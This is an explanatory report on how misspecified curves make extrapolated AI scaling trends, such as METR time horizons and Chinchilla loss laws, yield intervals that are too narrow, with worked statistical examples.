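# Misspecification risk in extrapolating AI scaling trends to forecast capabilities

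## How a capability trend becomes a forecast with an interval

Trend extrapolation is one of the main methods for forecasting what artificial intelligence (AI) systems will be able to do. A forecaster fits a curve to measurements of past systems, extends it to a later date or a larger training run, and reports the result with an interval around it. The curve is a statistical model, an equation with a few adjustable numbers (its parameters) that the forecaster estimates from the data. The model is misspecified if no values of those parameters reproduce the process that generated the data. For example, if growth is speeding up, a straight line is misspecified whatever its slope.

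The usual formulas for intervals assume that the curve has the right shape, so a correctly calculated interval can be narrow even when that shape is wrong.

METR, a research non-profit, tests AI systems on software tasks and tracks their time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a system completes half the time. For systems released between 2019 and 2025, METR estimated that the time horizon doubled every 196 days, with a 95% interval of 162 to 223 days. On the same tasks, its estimate for systems released since 2024 was 109 days. Over three years, doubling every 196 days multiplies the horizon by about 48, with a range of about 30 to 110 across the interval. Doubling every 109 days multiplies it by more than 1,000. The faster estimate rests on fewer systems and METR gave no interval for it, so some of the difference may be due to chance.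 Still, the first interval alone would have given a reader no reason to consider a thousandfold increase.

### Three kinds of trend

Forecasters extend three kinds of curve, and each has its own horizontal axis and its own weak points.

The most controlled is training loss against compute. Loss measures how badly a system predicts the text it is learning from, and compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in its training. Developers train a series of small systems and watch the loss fall as compute C rises. The usual equation is a power law with a floor:

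L(C) = L∞ + A·C^(−α)

Here L∞ is the loss that no amount of compute can remove, while A and α set the height and steepness of the decline. A tenfold increase in compute multiplies the excess above L∞ by 10^(−α), so with α = 0.1 it removes about a fifth of the excess. Researchers call a fitted relation like this, between performance and training resources, a scaling law. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) adds that the exponent describes only the family of systems the developer measured, over the range measured, which forecasters easily forget.

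Loss means little to someone who wants to know whether a system can do algebra, so the second kind of trend relates benchmark score to compute. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions, and the score Q is the share that the system gets right. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) fitted −log Q = A/C^α, where C is compute and A and α are fitted constants. This equation gives an S-shaped curve between zero and one. They kept the ratio of training text to system size near the one that the Chinchilla scaling laws recommend. Fitted to the smaller runs, the equation predicted scores for runs with up to 6.7 times more compute, with an average error of about two percentage points. These are good forecasts, but they were made over a short distance and under tight control. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable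 for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) studied a related trend, task performance against loss, using data that other groups had already published. A straight line (after a suitable transformation) fitted closely in only 39% of cases, and seemingly harmless changes to the set-up could alter the trend completely.

Time horizon against release date is the trend that gets the most public attention. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR fits a curve of success probability against human completion time for each system. A system's time horizon is the completion time at which its curve crosses 50%, which is about four minutes for GPT-4. On a base-2 logarithmic scale, each step up is one doubling, so a constant doubling time appears as a straight line.

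When a capability trend is plotted against release date, the date is a proxy for the money, hardware and ideas that the industry had accumulated by then. It doesn't cause the change in capability, whereas a developer's choice of how much compute to spend directly affects the loss. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, point out that release dates play no part in estimating the horizons themselves. People found the exponential pattern in the finished estimates, and no theory of AI progress fixed its shape in advance.

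### From a line to an interval

All three trends use a parametric form, a curve whose shape the analyst chooses in advance, leaving a few numbers to be estimated from the data. For the time horizon, the form is a line, y = a + b·x, where y is the base-2 logarithm of the horizon and x is the release date. A residual is the vertical gap between a measured point and the line. Least squares, the standard fitting method, chooses the a and b that minimize the sum of the squared residuals. Extrapolation means reading the line at a date outside the range of the data.

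Two kinds of interval can go around that reading. A confidence interval is a range for a fitted quantity, such as the height of the line in a given year. If the assumptions hold, and analysts repeated the exercise many times with fresh data, 95% of their 95% confidence intervals would contain the true value. A prediction interval is a range for a single future observation, such as the horizon of one system released that year. *Forecast Combination* (2016) distinguishes the two by noting that nobody can ever observe the fitted quantity, whereas somebody will eventually observe the predicted value. Only prediction intervals can therefore be checked directly against events. Their coverage is the share that contain the outcome, and well-calibrated 95% prediction intervals have 95% coverage.

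For a straight line, the standard error of its height at date x is

σ √( 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Sxx )

where σ is the typical scatter of the points around the line, n is the number of points, x̄ is their average date and Sxx is the sum of the squared distances of the dates from x̄. The term 1/n reflects doubt about the overall height of the line. The other term reflects doubt about its slope, and it grows with distance, because a small error in slope becomes a large error far away. A prediction interval also has to allow for the scatter of the new system around the line. That adds a further σ² to the variance, so the expression becomes σ √( 1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Sxx ).

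Suppose that thirty AI systems come out over six years, one every 0.2 years, and an analyst fits a line to the base-2 logarithm of their time horizons. The scatter σ is 0.8 doublings, so a typical system lies above or below the line by a factor of about 1.7. The average date is year 3, and Sxx is about 90. The analyst extrapolates to year 9, which is three years past the end of the data and six years from the average date. The standard error of the line there is 0.8 × √(0.033 + 0.400), or 0.53 doublings. With thirty points and two estimated parameters, a 95% interval extends 2.05 standard errors each way, or ±1.1 doublings. For a single new system, the standard error is 0.8 × √1.433, or 0.96 doublings, and the interval is ±2.0 doublings.

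| Where the analyst reads the line | 95% confidence interval | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|
| Year 3, middle of the data | ±0.3 doublings (factor of 1.2) | ±1.7 doublings (factor of 3.2) |
| Year 6, end of the data | ±0.6 (1.5) | ±1.7 (3.4) |
| Year 7, one year past | ±0.8 (1.7) | ±1.8 (3.5) |
| Year 9, three years past | ±1.1 (2.1) | ±2.0 (3.9) |

If the line is at 100 hours in year 9, the confidence interval runs from about 47 to 210 hours and the prediction interval from about 26 to 390. Uncertainty about the slope accounts for more than 90% of the variance behind the confidence interval. The slope's value does not appear in the formula, so the interval is equally wide whether progress is fast or slow.

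Real forecasts follow the same steps. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts scores from many benchmarks on one scale and estimates that leading systems gain 0.55 units of capability a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. Three more years at that rate add 1.65 units, which translates to a time horizon of 17 weeks by October 2028, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. The paper calls this extrapolation "naive" and advises caution, partly because AI systems may start to speed up AI research.

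### Four ways to miss

Prediction intervals are often too narrow even in ordinary forecasting. In *Prediction intervals too narrow* (2014), the statistician Rob Hyndman described a test he published in 2002 of exponential smoothing, a standard family of forecasting methods. Intervals with a nominal coverage of 95% contained between 71% and 87% of the outcomes. He attributed the shortfall to missing sources of uncertainty and listed four: random error, the parameter estimates, the choice of model, and whether the process behind the data continues. All four also apply to AI forecasts, though the exact percentages may not.

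For AI trends, it makes sense to group the sources of error a little differently, into four. The first is sampling noise, which produces both random error and parameter error. The straight-line formula accounts for both, but many time-series methods don't. *Why time series forecasts prediction intervals aren't as good as we'd hope* (2016) criticizes the standard intervals for typically including only random error. The second source is measurement error, which is separate because a time horizon is itself an estimate. The third is a wrong functional form, and the fourth is a change in the underlying process.

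Sampling noise is the chance variation in which systems were released and where they fell around the line. Another thirty systems from the same process would give a slightly different line, and the ±1.1 measures how much it would vary. Even this part of the interval assumes uncorrelated residuals, as the textbook section *Prediction intervals* states for forecasts several steps ahead. Systems from one developer share code, data and staff, so if one lies above the line, its successor probably will too. Thirty such systems contain less information than thirty independent ones, so the interval should be wider than the formula gives.

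The first source of measurement error is the human completion time assigned to each task. Nguyen and Fithian report that for 29% of METR's 228 tasks, this time is an expert's estimate, because timed attempts were missing or invalid. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and horizon estimates for the strongest systems depend most on those long tasks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic system released in February 2026. The 95% interval for this one data point runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, a span of 3.6 doublings. By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

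The formula accounts for such errors when they are independent, because they push some points up and others down, which adds to the scatter and so raises σ. An error common to all the points leaves the scatter unchanged, so the formula misses it. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran METR's analysis with uncertain human times. Ordinary uncertainty widened the intervals on individual horizons by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, though the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. In the thirty-system example, a shift of that size would move the whole line by 1.2 doublings, more than the interval's ±1.1, without changing any residual. The doubling time could still be wrong if the people who attempted the harder tasks were also more skilled,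 because the error would then grow with task length and tilt the line. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test for that.

A forecast can also fail because the underlying process changes, even if the curve was right for every system in the data. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, acknowledges that trend extrapolation assumes continuity and cannot predict breakthroughs or plateaus. Even a mundane change, such as additional training after the main run, can move the whole curve of score against compute. According to *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), this training can shift benchmark scores substantially while the compute of the main run stays the same.

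A larger change may already be under way. METR examined the pace of research at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times, and that most of the acceleration probably came from AI doing AI research. Outsiders can check only part of this, because in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Suppose that the line in the thirty-system example rises by two doublings a year and that the pace doubles just after the last data point. By year 9 the typical system would be six doublings above the line, three times the half-width of the prediction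 interval. A pace only 1.3 times as fast would still produce a gap of 1.8 doublings, nearly the full half-width.

The remaining problem is the wrong form, where the curve does not describe even the process that produced the existing data. The standard error is calculated from the scatter, the number of points and their dates, so it does not account for the possibility that the trend is not a line. A severe bend within the data would enlarge the residuals and leave a visible pattern in them, which is why Zhao and Ren recommend looking for trends in the residuals and testing the fit on runs held out of it. A gentle bend can be undetectable in six years of scattered data and still change the result for year 9 a great deal. Adding more data of the same kind narrows the confidence interval whether or not growth follows a line. With 120 systems over the same six years, it shrinks from ±1.1 to ±0.5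 doublings. *Prediction Intervals* (Chatfield, 1998) makes the general point that the most common intervals are conditional on a best-fitting model and tend to be too narrow, because forecasts are often less accurate than the fit to past data would suggest.

The bootstrap computes the interval by repeated resampling instead of a formula. In the example, the analyst would draw thirty systems at random from the thirty, allowing repeats, fit a new line, record its height in year 9, and do this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the heights is the interval. This method does not need the scatter to follow a bell curve, and Chatfield counts resampling among the procedures that depend less on a fitted model. But every refit is still a straight line, so the interval does not account for the possibility that the trend bends.

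METR used a bootstrap to calculate its interval of 162 to 223 days for the doubling time. Each refit used a new sample of task families, tasks and runs, and estimated one constant doubling time for the whole period from 2019 to 2025. The spread of these estimates measures how much the doubling time depends on which tasks and runs were sampled. Because every refit assumed a constant doubling time, the interval doesn't account for the possibility that it shortened in 2024.

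## What an interval means when the fitted curve is wrong

If the doubling time shortened between 2019 and 2025, METR's interval has no single true doubling time to contain. Statisticians worked out between the 1960s and the 1980s what an interval measures when the fitted curve is wrong.

### What the estimate approaches

Analysts usually estimate a model's parameters by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the values under which the observed data would have been most probable. For a straight line with bell-shaped scatter of constant size, this gives the same line as least squares. The standard textbook justification is that the estimate approaches the true parameter value as data accumulate, which assumes that the model has a true value to approach.

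White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, showed that when the assumed model is wrong, the estimate still converges to a well-defined limit, but this limit may or may not be the quantity the analyst cares about. The standard significance tests also become invalid. Berk and Huber had independently studied part of this problem in the 1960s.

The limit is the parameter value that makes the model's distribution as close as possible to the real one, with closeness measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

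D(θ) = E[ log p(y) − log f(y; θ) ]

Here p(y) is the probability of an observation y under the real process, f(y; θ) is its probability under the model with parameters θ, and E is the average over data that the real process generates. The divergence is zero if the two distributions match and positive otherwise. For a fair coin, the divergence is 0.02 for a model that gives heads a 60% chance and 0.51 for one that gives heads a 90% chance.

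The term log p(y) does not involve θ, so minimizing D means maximizing the average of log f(y; θ). The log-likelihood of a large sample, divided by the number of observations, is very close to that average, so maximizing the likelihood approximately minimizes D. *Generalized Information Matrix Tests for Detecting Model Misspecification* (Golden, Henley and colleagues, 2016), which White co-wrote, calls the value of θ at the minimum the pseudo-true parameter and reserves "true" for a value that reproduces the real distribution exactly.

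For a straight-line trend, the divergence reduces to the average squared gap between the line and the real curve, apart from some constants. The pseudo-true line is therefore the one with the smallest average squared gap over the dates when systems were released. Dates after the last release have no weight in that average, so the line that best fits 2019 to 2025 can still be a poor guide to 2028.

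When the fitted line has the wrong shape, its confidence interval at best contains the height of the pseudo-true line at the stated rate. The pseudo-true line is the line that best approximates the real curve. *Assumption Lean Regression* (2018) distinguishes the gap between the estimated line and this best line, which shrinks at the usual rate as data accumulate, from the gap between the best line and the real curve, which does not shrink.

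### How a small bend becomes a large error

The size of that second gap is easy to calculate for a gentle bend. Suppose that the real trend is

y = a + b·t + c·t²

where y is the base-2 logarithm of the time horizon and t is the date in years, and that an analyst fits a straight line to systems spread evenly from year 0 to year T.

It helps to measure time from the middle of the data, so let u = t − T/2. The straight part of the trend causes no trouble, because a line can match it exactly. That leaves the bend, which in terms of u is c·u² plus another straight part. The curve u² is symmetric around the middle of the data, so the line that fits it best is flat, at the average value of u² over the period. That average is T²/12. The gap between the real curve and the best line is therefore

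c·(u² − T²/12)

At a date h years past the end of the data, u = T/2 + h. Substituting this gives the extrapolation error:

c·(h² + T·h + T²/6)

The earlier example had thirty systems over six years, with a scatter of 0.8 doublings. If b is 1.5 and c is 1/12, a value chosen only for illustration, growth starts at 1.5 doublings a year, reaches 2.5 by the end of the data and would be 3 by year 9. The doubling time therefore falls from eight months to about five and then to four. The best-fitting line has a constant slope of two doublings a year. It stays close to the real curve within the data, where the curve is half a doubling above the line at both ends and a quarter of a doubling below it in the middle. Past the data, the gap grows quickly.

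| Distance past the data | Real curve above the best line | 95% confidence interval | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 0.50 doublings (factor of 1.4) | ±0.6 | ±1.7 |
| 1 year | 1.08 (2.1) | ±0.8 | ±1.8 |
| 2 years | 1.83 (3.6) | ±0.9 | ±1.9 |
| 3 years | 2.75 (6.7) | ±1.1 | ±2.0 |

The error exceeds the half-width of the confidence interval after one year and the half-width of the prediction interval after three. If the line is at 100 hours in year 9, the real curve is at about 670 hours, while the upper limit of the prediction interval is about 390.

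If the analyst repeated the exercise many times with fresh data, fewer than 1% of the confidence intervals for year 9 would contain the height of the real curve, and just under a quarter of the prediction intervals would contain the next system's horizon.

The width of the confidence interval depends on the number of systems n and the scatter σ, but the error from fitting the wrong curve depends on neither. Far from the data, the interval widens roughly in proportion to the extrapolation distance h, while the error grows with h². If the true trend keeps bending, the error will therefore eventually exceed the interval. A smaller curvature c delays this, while less scatter makes it happen sooner by narrowing the interval.

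With 120 systems instead of thirty, the confidence interval narrows to ±0.5 doublings, but the error is still 2.75 doublings. The prediction interval's coverage falls to about 12%, because the extra data reduce the uncertainty about the slope that had widened the interval. An analyst who never questions the line therefore gets a less reliable prediction interval from more data.

### What robust standard errors repair

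White's theory also gives the correct variance of the estimate around the pseudo-true value. For n observations it is approximately

A⁻¹·B·A⁻¹ / n

Statisticians call this the sandwich variance because B sits between two copies of A⁻¹. The matrix A measures the curvature of the log-likelihood at the pseudo-true value, or how sharply the fit gets worse as the parameters move away from it. The matrix B is the average outer product of the score, which is the slope of one observation's log-likelihood. It measures how much observations differ in the parameter changes that would improve their fit.

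When the model is correct, A and B are equal, and the formula reduces to A⁻¹/n, the variance that standard software reports. A and B generally differ when the model is misspecified. Suppose an analyst estimates an average and assumes the data have a variance of 1 when the true variance is 4. Then A is 1 and B is 4. The standard formula gives a variance of 1/n, while the sandwich formula gives the correct 4/n.

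The correction can matter a good deal. In *Models as Approximations I*, Buja, Brown and colleagues (2019) related the number of homeless people in 505 Los Angeles census tracts to demographics and building use. Sandwich standard errors ranged from 0.58 to 1.84 times the usual ones, depending on the variable. The share of industrial property had looked clearly related to homelessness, with an estimate 2.8 of the usual standard errors from zero, but the estimate was only 1.5 sandwich standard errors from zero.

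Their paper also shows that the bootstrap solves the same problem if the analyst resamples whole observations, as in the thirty-system example. In the Los Angeles data, the resulting standard errors agreed closely with the sandwich estimates. The alternative method, keeping the x-values fixed and resampling only the residuals, assumes that the line is right.

The statistician David Freedman objected that the sandwich estimator addresses variance, the less important problem, and "ignores bias, which may be appreciable". If the model is nearly correct, he argued in *On the So-Called "Huber Sandwich Estimator" and "Robust Standard Errors"* (2006), the usual standard errors are nearly correct too and the sandwich adds little. If the model is seriously wrong, the sandwich may fix the variance, but the parameters probably mean nothing, except perhaps as descriptive statistics.

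Freedman is right in the thirty-system example. The sandwich formula makes the standard error at year 9 only about 2% larger than the usual one, so the confidence interval still rounds to ±1.1 doublings. The error remains 2.75 doublings.

Using the sandwich is reasonable when the analyst wants only a descriptive statistic, but this defence doesn't extend to forecasting. The average rate of growth between 2019 and 2025 is meaningful even if growth was speeding up, and the sandwich gives a correct interval for it. *Assumption Lean Regression* argues along these lines, but adds that predictions from a best approximation are for populations rather than for fixed x-values. A capability forecast is a prediction at a fixed x-value outside the population that the line summarizes.

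King and Roberts (2014), in *How Robust Standard Errors Expose Methodological Problems They Do Not Fix*, suggest using robust standard errors to detect misspecification. A large difference between robust and usual standard errors is evidence that the model is wrong, and they recommend finding out why before reporting anything. They also warn that a misspecified model biases the estimates of all but a few quantities, whichever standard errors the analyst uses. Comparing the two standard errors is a sensible check that takes little effort, but it would fail in this example because a difference of 2% is too small to make anyone suspect the model.

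### The best line depends on the dates

If the real relation is a straight line, a line fitted to the data has the same slope, apart from noise, wherever the data lie. Buja and colleagues point out that this is no longer true when the real relation is curved, because the slope then also depends on the distribution of x-values.

For the bend in the example, the best line through the first two years rises by 1.67 doublings a year, a doubling time of 7.2 months. The best line through the last two years rises by 2.33 a year, a doubling time of 5.1 months. The difference comes entirely from the steady acceleration present throughout. The fitted line also depends on how releases are spaced. If the release rate had grown in proportion to the time since year 0, the best line through all six years would rise by 2.1 doublings a year instead of 2.0, and it would miss the real curve in year 9 by 2.25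 doublings instead of 2.75.

Two careful teams could therefore fit the same model to the same benchmark, report doubling times whose intervals barely overlap, and both be right about their own best-fitting line. In an earlier version of the paper, *Models as Approximations, Part I* (2014), Buja, Berk and colleagues say that such seemingly contradictory results can be compatible if the real relation is curved and the studies sampled different ranges. METR's estimates of 196 and 109 days could be an example, although a sudden change in 2024 could also have produced them.

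Curvature also makes the fitted slope vary from sample to sample. Even if the real relation is a curve with no noise, two samples with different dates produce different fitted lines. The usual standard error formula leaves out this variation because it treats the dates as fixed, but the sandwich estimator and a bootstrap that resamples whole observations include it.

A forecaster who suspects a bend may fit only recent data, which reduces the error. A line through the last two years of the example would miss by 1.3 doublings in year 9, less than half as much as before. But those two years are a short period and include only ten systems, so the confidence interval widens from ±1.1 doublings to about ±4.1. The reader is probably better served by this visible uncertainty than by the larger error that the narrow interval hid, although the forecast no longer looks very informative.

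The 2014 version of the paper also warns that a model is more likely to look correct over a narrow range. Over two years, the same bend puts the real curve only 0.06 doublings above the best-fitting line at either end. With a scatter of 0.8, no plot or test would reveal the bend, so a short series that fits a line well is weak evidence that the trend is straight.

### Bayesian intervals have the same problem

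Bayesian analysis treats uncertainty about the parameters directly. The analyst starts with a prior probability distribution over parameter values and uses the data to update it to a posterior. A 95% credible interval contains 95% of the posterior probability. The Bernstein–von Mises theorem shows that credible intervals and confidence intervals nearly coincide when the model is well-behaved and correctly specified and there is plenty of data.

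*The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2012) shows that when the model is wrong, the posterior concentrates around the pseudo-true parameter as data accumulate, and the maximum likelihood estimate converges to the same value. However, the posterior variance approaches A⁻¹/n instead of the sandwich variance. The credible interval is therefore centered correctly for the pseudo-true value but has the wrong width.

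Kleijn and van der Vaart use the same example that illustrated the sandwich above, in which an average is estimated on the assumption that the variance is 1. The 95% credible interval extends 1.96/√n on either side of the estimate, whatever the data's true variance. It contains the true average only about 67% of the time if the true standard deviation is 2, and almost always if it is 0.5. They note that coverage can be arbitrarily close to 0 or 1.

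Here the pseudo-true value is the real average, so an interval of the correct width would solve the problem. Some later methods try to correct the width. *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020) examines ways to choose a "learning rate", a power to which the analyst raises the likelihood to make the data count for more or less. But even a successful correction only makes the interval cover the model's best approximation to the truth at the stated rate. *Reliable Bayesian Inference in Misspecified Models* (2023) defines a well-calibrated credible set this way, as one that contains the pseudo-true value at that rate.

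A Bayesian who considers only straight lines gives every curved trend a prior probability of zero, which no amount of data can raise. The real height in year 9 is about five posterior standard deviations from the posterior's centre with thirty systems, and about ten with 120. The distance grows because the posterior narrows around a wrong value as more systems are added, at the same rate as the intervals from other methods.

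A richer prior helps if it includes a distribution close to the true one, but flexibility alone does not guarantee this. Kleijn and van der Vaart showed in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) that even in models with infinitely many parameters, the posterior concentrates near the distributions in the prior's support that are closest to the true one. If the support contains nothing close to the true distribution, the posterior will not concentrate near it.

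### Whether the analyst would notice

The obvious safeguard is to test for a bend. The analyst adds a t² term, refits the model and divides the estimate of c by its standard error to get a t-statistic. With thirty systems, a conventional 5% test rejects the straight line if the t-statistic is beyond ±2.05. If systems are evenly spaced, its expected value is about

(c/σ) · T² · √(n/180)

In the example, this is 1.5. The test's power, the probability that it detects the bend, is only about 0.3, so about seven times out of ten the analyst would find no significant curvature, keep the line and report an interval that misses the real curve.

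A non-significant result provides very little information here because the 95% interval for c extends about 0.11 either side of the estimate. Even an estimate of exactly zero would be compatible with a bend larger than the example's 0.083 in either direction.

The test is significant only when the estimate of c is about 0.11 or more, a third above the real value. An analyst who adds the t² term only after a significant result will therefore tend to overestimate c when they add it. The 2014 version of *Models as Approximations* raises the general problem that choosing a model by looking at diagnostics invalidates the standard intervals the analyst then calculates from it.

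With 120 systems over six years, the expected t-statistic doubles to 3.1 and the power rises to about 0.86. The same extra data that narrow the misleading interval would therefore usually expose the bend, if the analyst tests for one. Lengthening the series helps far more than adding systems within the same period, because the expected t-statistic grows with T² but only with the square root of n. Adding ten systems over two more years would raise it as much as adding ninety within the original six. But forecasters would have to wait for those data, and by then two of the three years they wanted to forecast would have passed.

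Plotting the residuals against date is a useful first step because it can reveal problems that a test for a t² term would miss, such as a jump or a single odd system. A bend would appear as residuals that are high at both ends and low in the middle. In the example, the residuals would average 0.11 doublings above zero in the first two years, 0.22 below in the middle two and 0.11 above in the last two. Each average covers ten systems and has a standard error of about 0.25, so the pattern would be hard to see. Correlated residuals make plots even harder to read. For example, several strong releases in a row from one developer can produce an upward curve at the end of the data with no change in the underlying trend.

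Holding out the latest data comes closer to the real task because it tests an extrapolation. The analyst could fit a line to the first four years and compare it with the ten systems from the last two. Those systems would average 0.67 doublings above the extended line, with a standard error of 0.56, which is suggestive at best. This check is less likely than the t² test to detect this particular bend, and it extrapolates one year on average, while the forecast extrapolates three. Its advantage is that the analyst does not need to guess the form of the departure beforehand.

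For larger datasets, general tests based on White's theory compare estimates of A and B. If the two differ by more than chance allows, the model is misspecified. Golden and colleagues found that their versions of the test performed well in the larger of their simulated samples, which ranged from 1,000 to 16,000 observations. No trend in frontier AI systems has close to that many data points. Passing the test is also only weak evidence that a model is correct, because A and B can be equal in a model that is wrong.

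Their simulation shows that a wrong model can fit the data almost as well as the correct one. They generated data from one equation and fitted two models: the correct one, and another that omitted two terms, included an irrelevant variable and used a wrong transformation. The measure of misfit was 9,295.69 for the correct model and 9,295.94 for the wrong one. Scores on a criterion that estimates performance on new data were also too close to separate the models, at 9,303.6 and 9,305.6 respectively. That criterion covers only new data from the same range. Two curves can be practically indistinguishable within that range and still diverge outside it, so a high R² for a capability trend does not show that the trend will extrapolate correctly.

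An analyst who thinks the trend may bend can keep the t² term in the model whether or not it is significant. The confidence interval for year 9 then widens from ±1.1 doublings to about ±3.8, which is a factor of 14 in each direction. Most of the extra width comes from not knowing c. To narrow the interval again, the analyst needs evidence about the curve's shape from outside these thirty points, and has to say what it is.

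## Predicting loss and benchmark scores from training compute

AI developers can learn the shape of a trend more easily than outside forecasters can, because they can choose the size and training text of every run, train hundreds of small systems, and then check a prediction by training a larger one. Training loss should be the easiest quantity to extrapolate, and the predictions are often accurate. The failures have several causes, and only some involve a wrong formula.

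### The Chinchilla law

The most widely used formula comes from Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who used their results in 2022 to design a system called Chinchilla:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the training loss. N is the system's size, counted in weights, the numbers that training adjusts. D is the amount of training text, counted in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited size and text. The other two terms are the extra loss from limited size and from limited text. A and B set how large these terms are, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow.

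Training takes about 6·N·D arithmetic operations, so a developer with a fixed compute budget C has to trade model size N against the amount of training text D. Replacing D with C/(6N) and minimizing the loss shows that the best size grows as C^(β/(α+β)). If α and β are equal, the best size and the best amount of text both grow as the square root of compute. When both are chosen this way, the two terms added to the loss floor shrink as C^(−αβ/(α+β)), which gives the simpler power law with a floor, in which loss depends on compute alone.

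To fit the law, analysts compare the logarithms of the predicted and measured losses, so a 1% error counts equally at every scale. They penalize each residual with the Huber loss, which grows with the square of small residuals but only in proportion to large ones, so that a few outlying runs don't dominate the fit. No formula directly gives the values of the five parameters that minimize the total penalty, or misfit, so analysts use a local optimizer, a program that adjusts the parameters step by step to reduce the misfit until it stops making progress. Because the optimizer can settle on values that are better than those nearby but not the best overall, analysts start it from many points, 4,500 in the standard grid, and keep the best result.

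### An interval that needed 600,000 experiments

Hoffmann's team used three methods to estimate how the best model size grows with compute. Two gave exponents close to 0.5. The third, which fitted the law above, gave 0.454, with a reported interval of only 0.454 to 0.455.

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) checked the third result by recovering the data for 240 runs from the positions and colors of the points in a published figure. Their refit gave an exponent of 0.513 with a standard error of 0.018, so the 80% interval is about 0.05 wide, roughly 50 times wider than the published one. Because the width shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, matching the published interval would take 2,500 times as many runs, or about 600,000. Hoffmann's team probably ran fewer than 500.

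One of the original authors then explained that the team's software had averaged the penalties over the runs instead of summing them. This made the misfit so small that the optimizer stopped before reaching the best fit. The same early stopping in the bootstrap left the parameters close to their starting values in each refit, so the refits nearly coincided, and the team mistook this for precision. The published paper also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the text term by about 13% for a run with 100 billion tokens.

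The errors affected the recommended amount of training data as well as the confidence interval. The original fit implied that developers should use about 70 training tokens per parameter, although DeepMind had trained Chinchilla with 20. The corrected fit implies about 20, in line with the other two methods.

This was a computational error that better software fixed, whereas a misspecified formula would still be wrong after perfect optimization. The two problems can look alike, and Besiroglu and colleagues note that the conflict between the three methods might at first have seemed to be caused by the formula. They calculated their own interval on the assumption that the formula is right, and they left five runs out of their main fit. Those runs used very little training text for the size of their models, and they were the only ones that the formula described badly.

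### Different fits with almost the same misfit

Even with a perfect optimizer, very different parameter values can fit the same runs almost equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event.

Suppose that a developer's runs span three orders of magnitude of compute, and let c be compute divided by its value in the middle of that range. Consider two curves:

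L = 1.80 + 0.90·c^(−0.18)

L = 1.68 + 1.03·c^(−0.16)

The two curves never differ by more than half a percent within the data. One has a higher floor and a faster decline than the other, and they are hard to tell apart while the loss is still far above both floors. At 300 times the compute of the largest run, the higher-floor curve predicts a loss of 1.97 and the other predicts 1.92. That gap is only 3%, but if the higher-floor curve is right, reaching 1.92 takes more than eight times as much compute as the other curve predicts.

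Both curves have the same form, so this ambiguity exists even if the form is right. It is a kind of sampling uncertainty, and a correctly calculated confidence interval would include both curves, but analysts often report only the best fit their optimizer found.

*Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) presents a method for finding a fit that is guaranteed to be within a chosen tolerance of the best possible one. The method, branch and bound, searches boxes, each of which specifies a range of values for every parameter. It first rewrites the scaling law so that raising any parameter can only raise the predicted losses. The lowest and highest corners of a box then give the lowest and highest loss that any fit inside it can predict for each run. If a measured loss lies outside that range, every fit in the box must miss it by at least its distance from the range. Adding up the penalties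 for these misses gives a lower limit on the misfit anywhere in the box. If that limit is worse than the misfit of the best fit found so far, the program discards the box. Otherwise it cuts the box in half and repeats the calculation for each half. It stops when no remaining box could improve on the best fit found by more than the tolerance. A variant finds the highest and lowest predictions, at any chosen scale, among all fits that are within a set tolerance of the best.

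Mlodozeniec and Frei applied the standard method to four real datasets: 123 of the Chinchilla runs, 133 runs that Meta published with Llama 3, 149 runs by Krajewski and colleagues, and 81 runs from Delphi, an open set of training experiments. With 3,125 starting points, the standard method's misfit was between 2% and 180% above the minimum. They then searched for other fits that matched the data at least as well as the standard one, and compared their predictions at 300 times the largest training compute. The extreme fits' predictions of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the dataset.

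Part of that range reflects poor optimization, because fewer alternatives would have matched a better standard fit. But the search for extreme fits was local and may have missed some. The two researchers did not have enough computing power to guarantee limits for the five-parameter law at such tight tolerances.

They did obtain guaranteed limits for a simpler case, in which a three-parameter law was fitted to ten simulated losses with 2% noise. Two fits, both within 1% of the minimum misfit, differed by a factor of 74.6 in the compute they predicted for the same loss at 300 times the training range. With only ten observations, a 1% increase in misfit is negligible evidence against a fit, so a 95% interval would be even wider.

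However, the fitted law was also misspecified in this simulation. Mlodozeniec and Frei generated the data from two power laws joined at a break, with no floor, and fitted a single power law with a floor. The true loss at the far point is about 0.045, but all the fits within 1% of the best predict between 0.12 and 0.24. The near-equal fits therefore revealed a large ambiguity, but their range did not include the true loss. In another simulation, they fitted the correct form, and the near-equal fits again diverged with scale. The tolerance there was about 90 times the minimum misfit, so that example shows the pattern but not its usual size.

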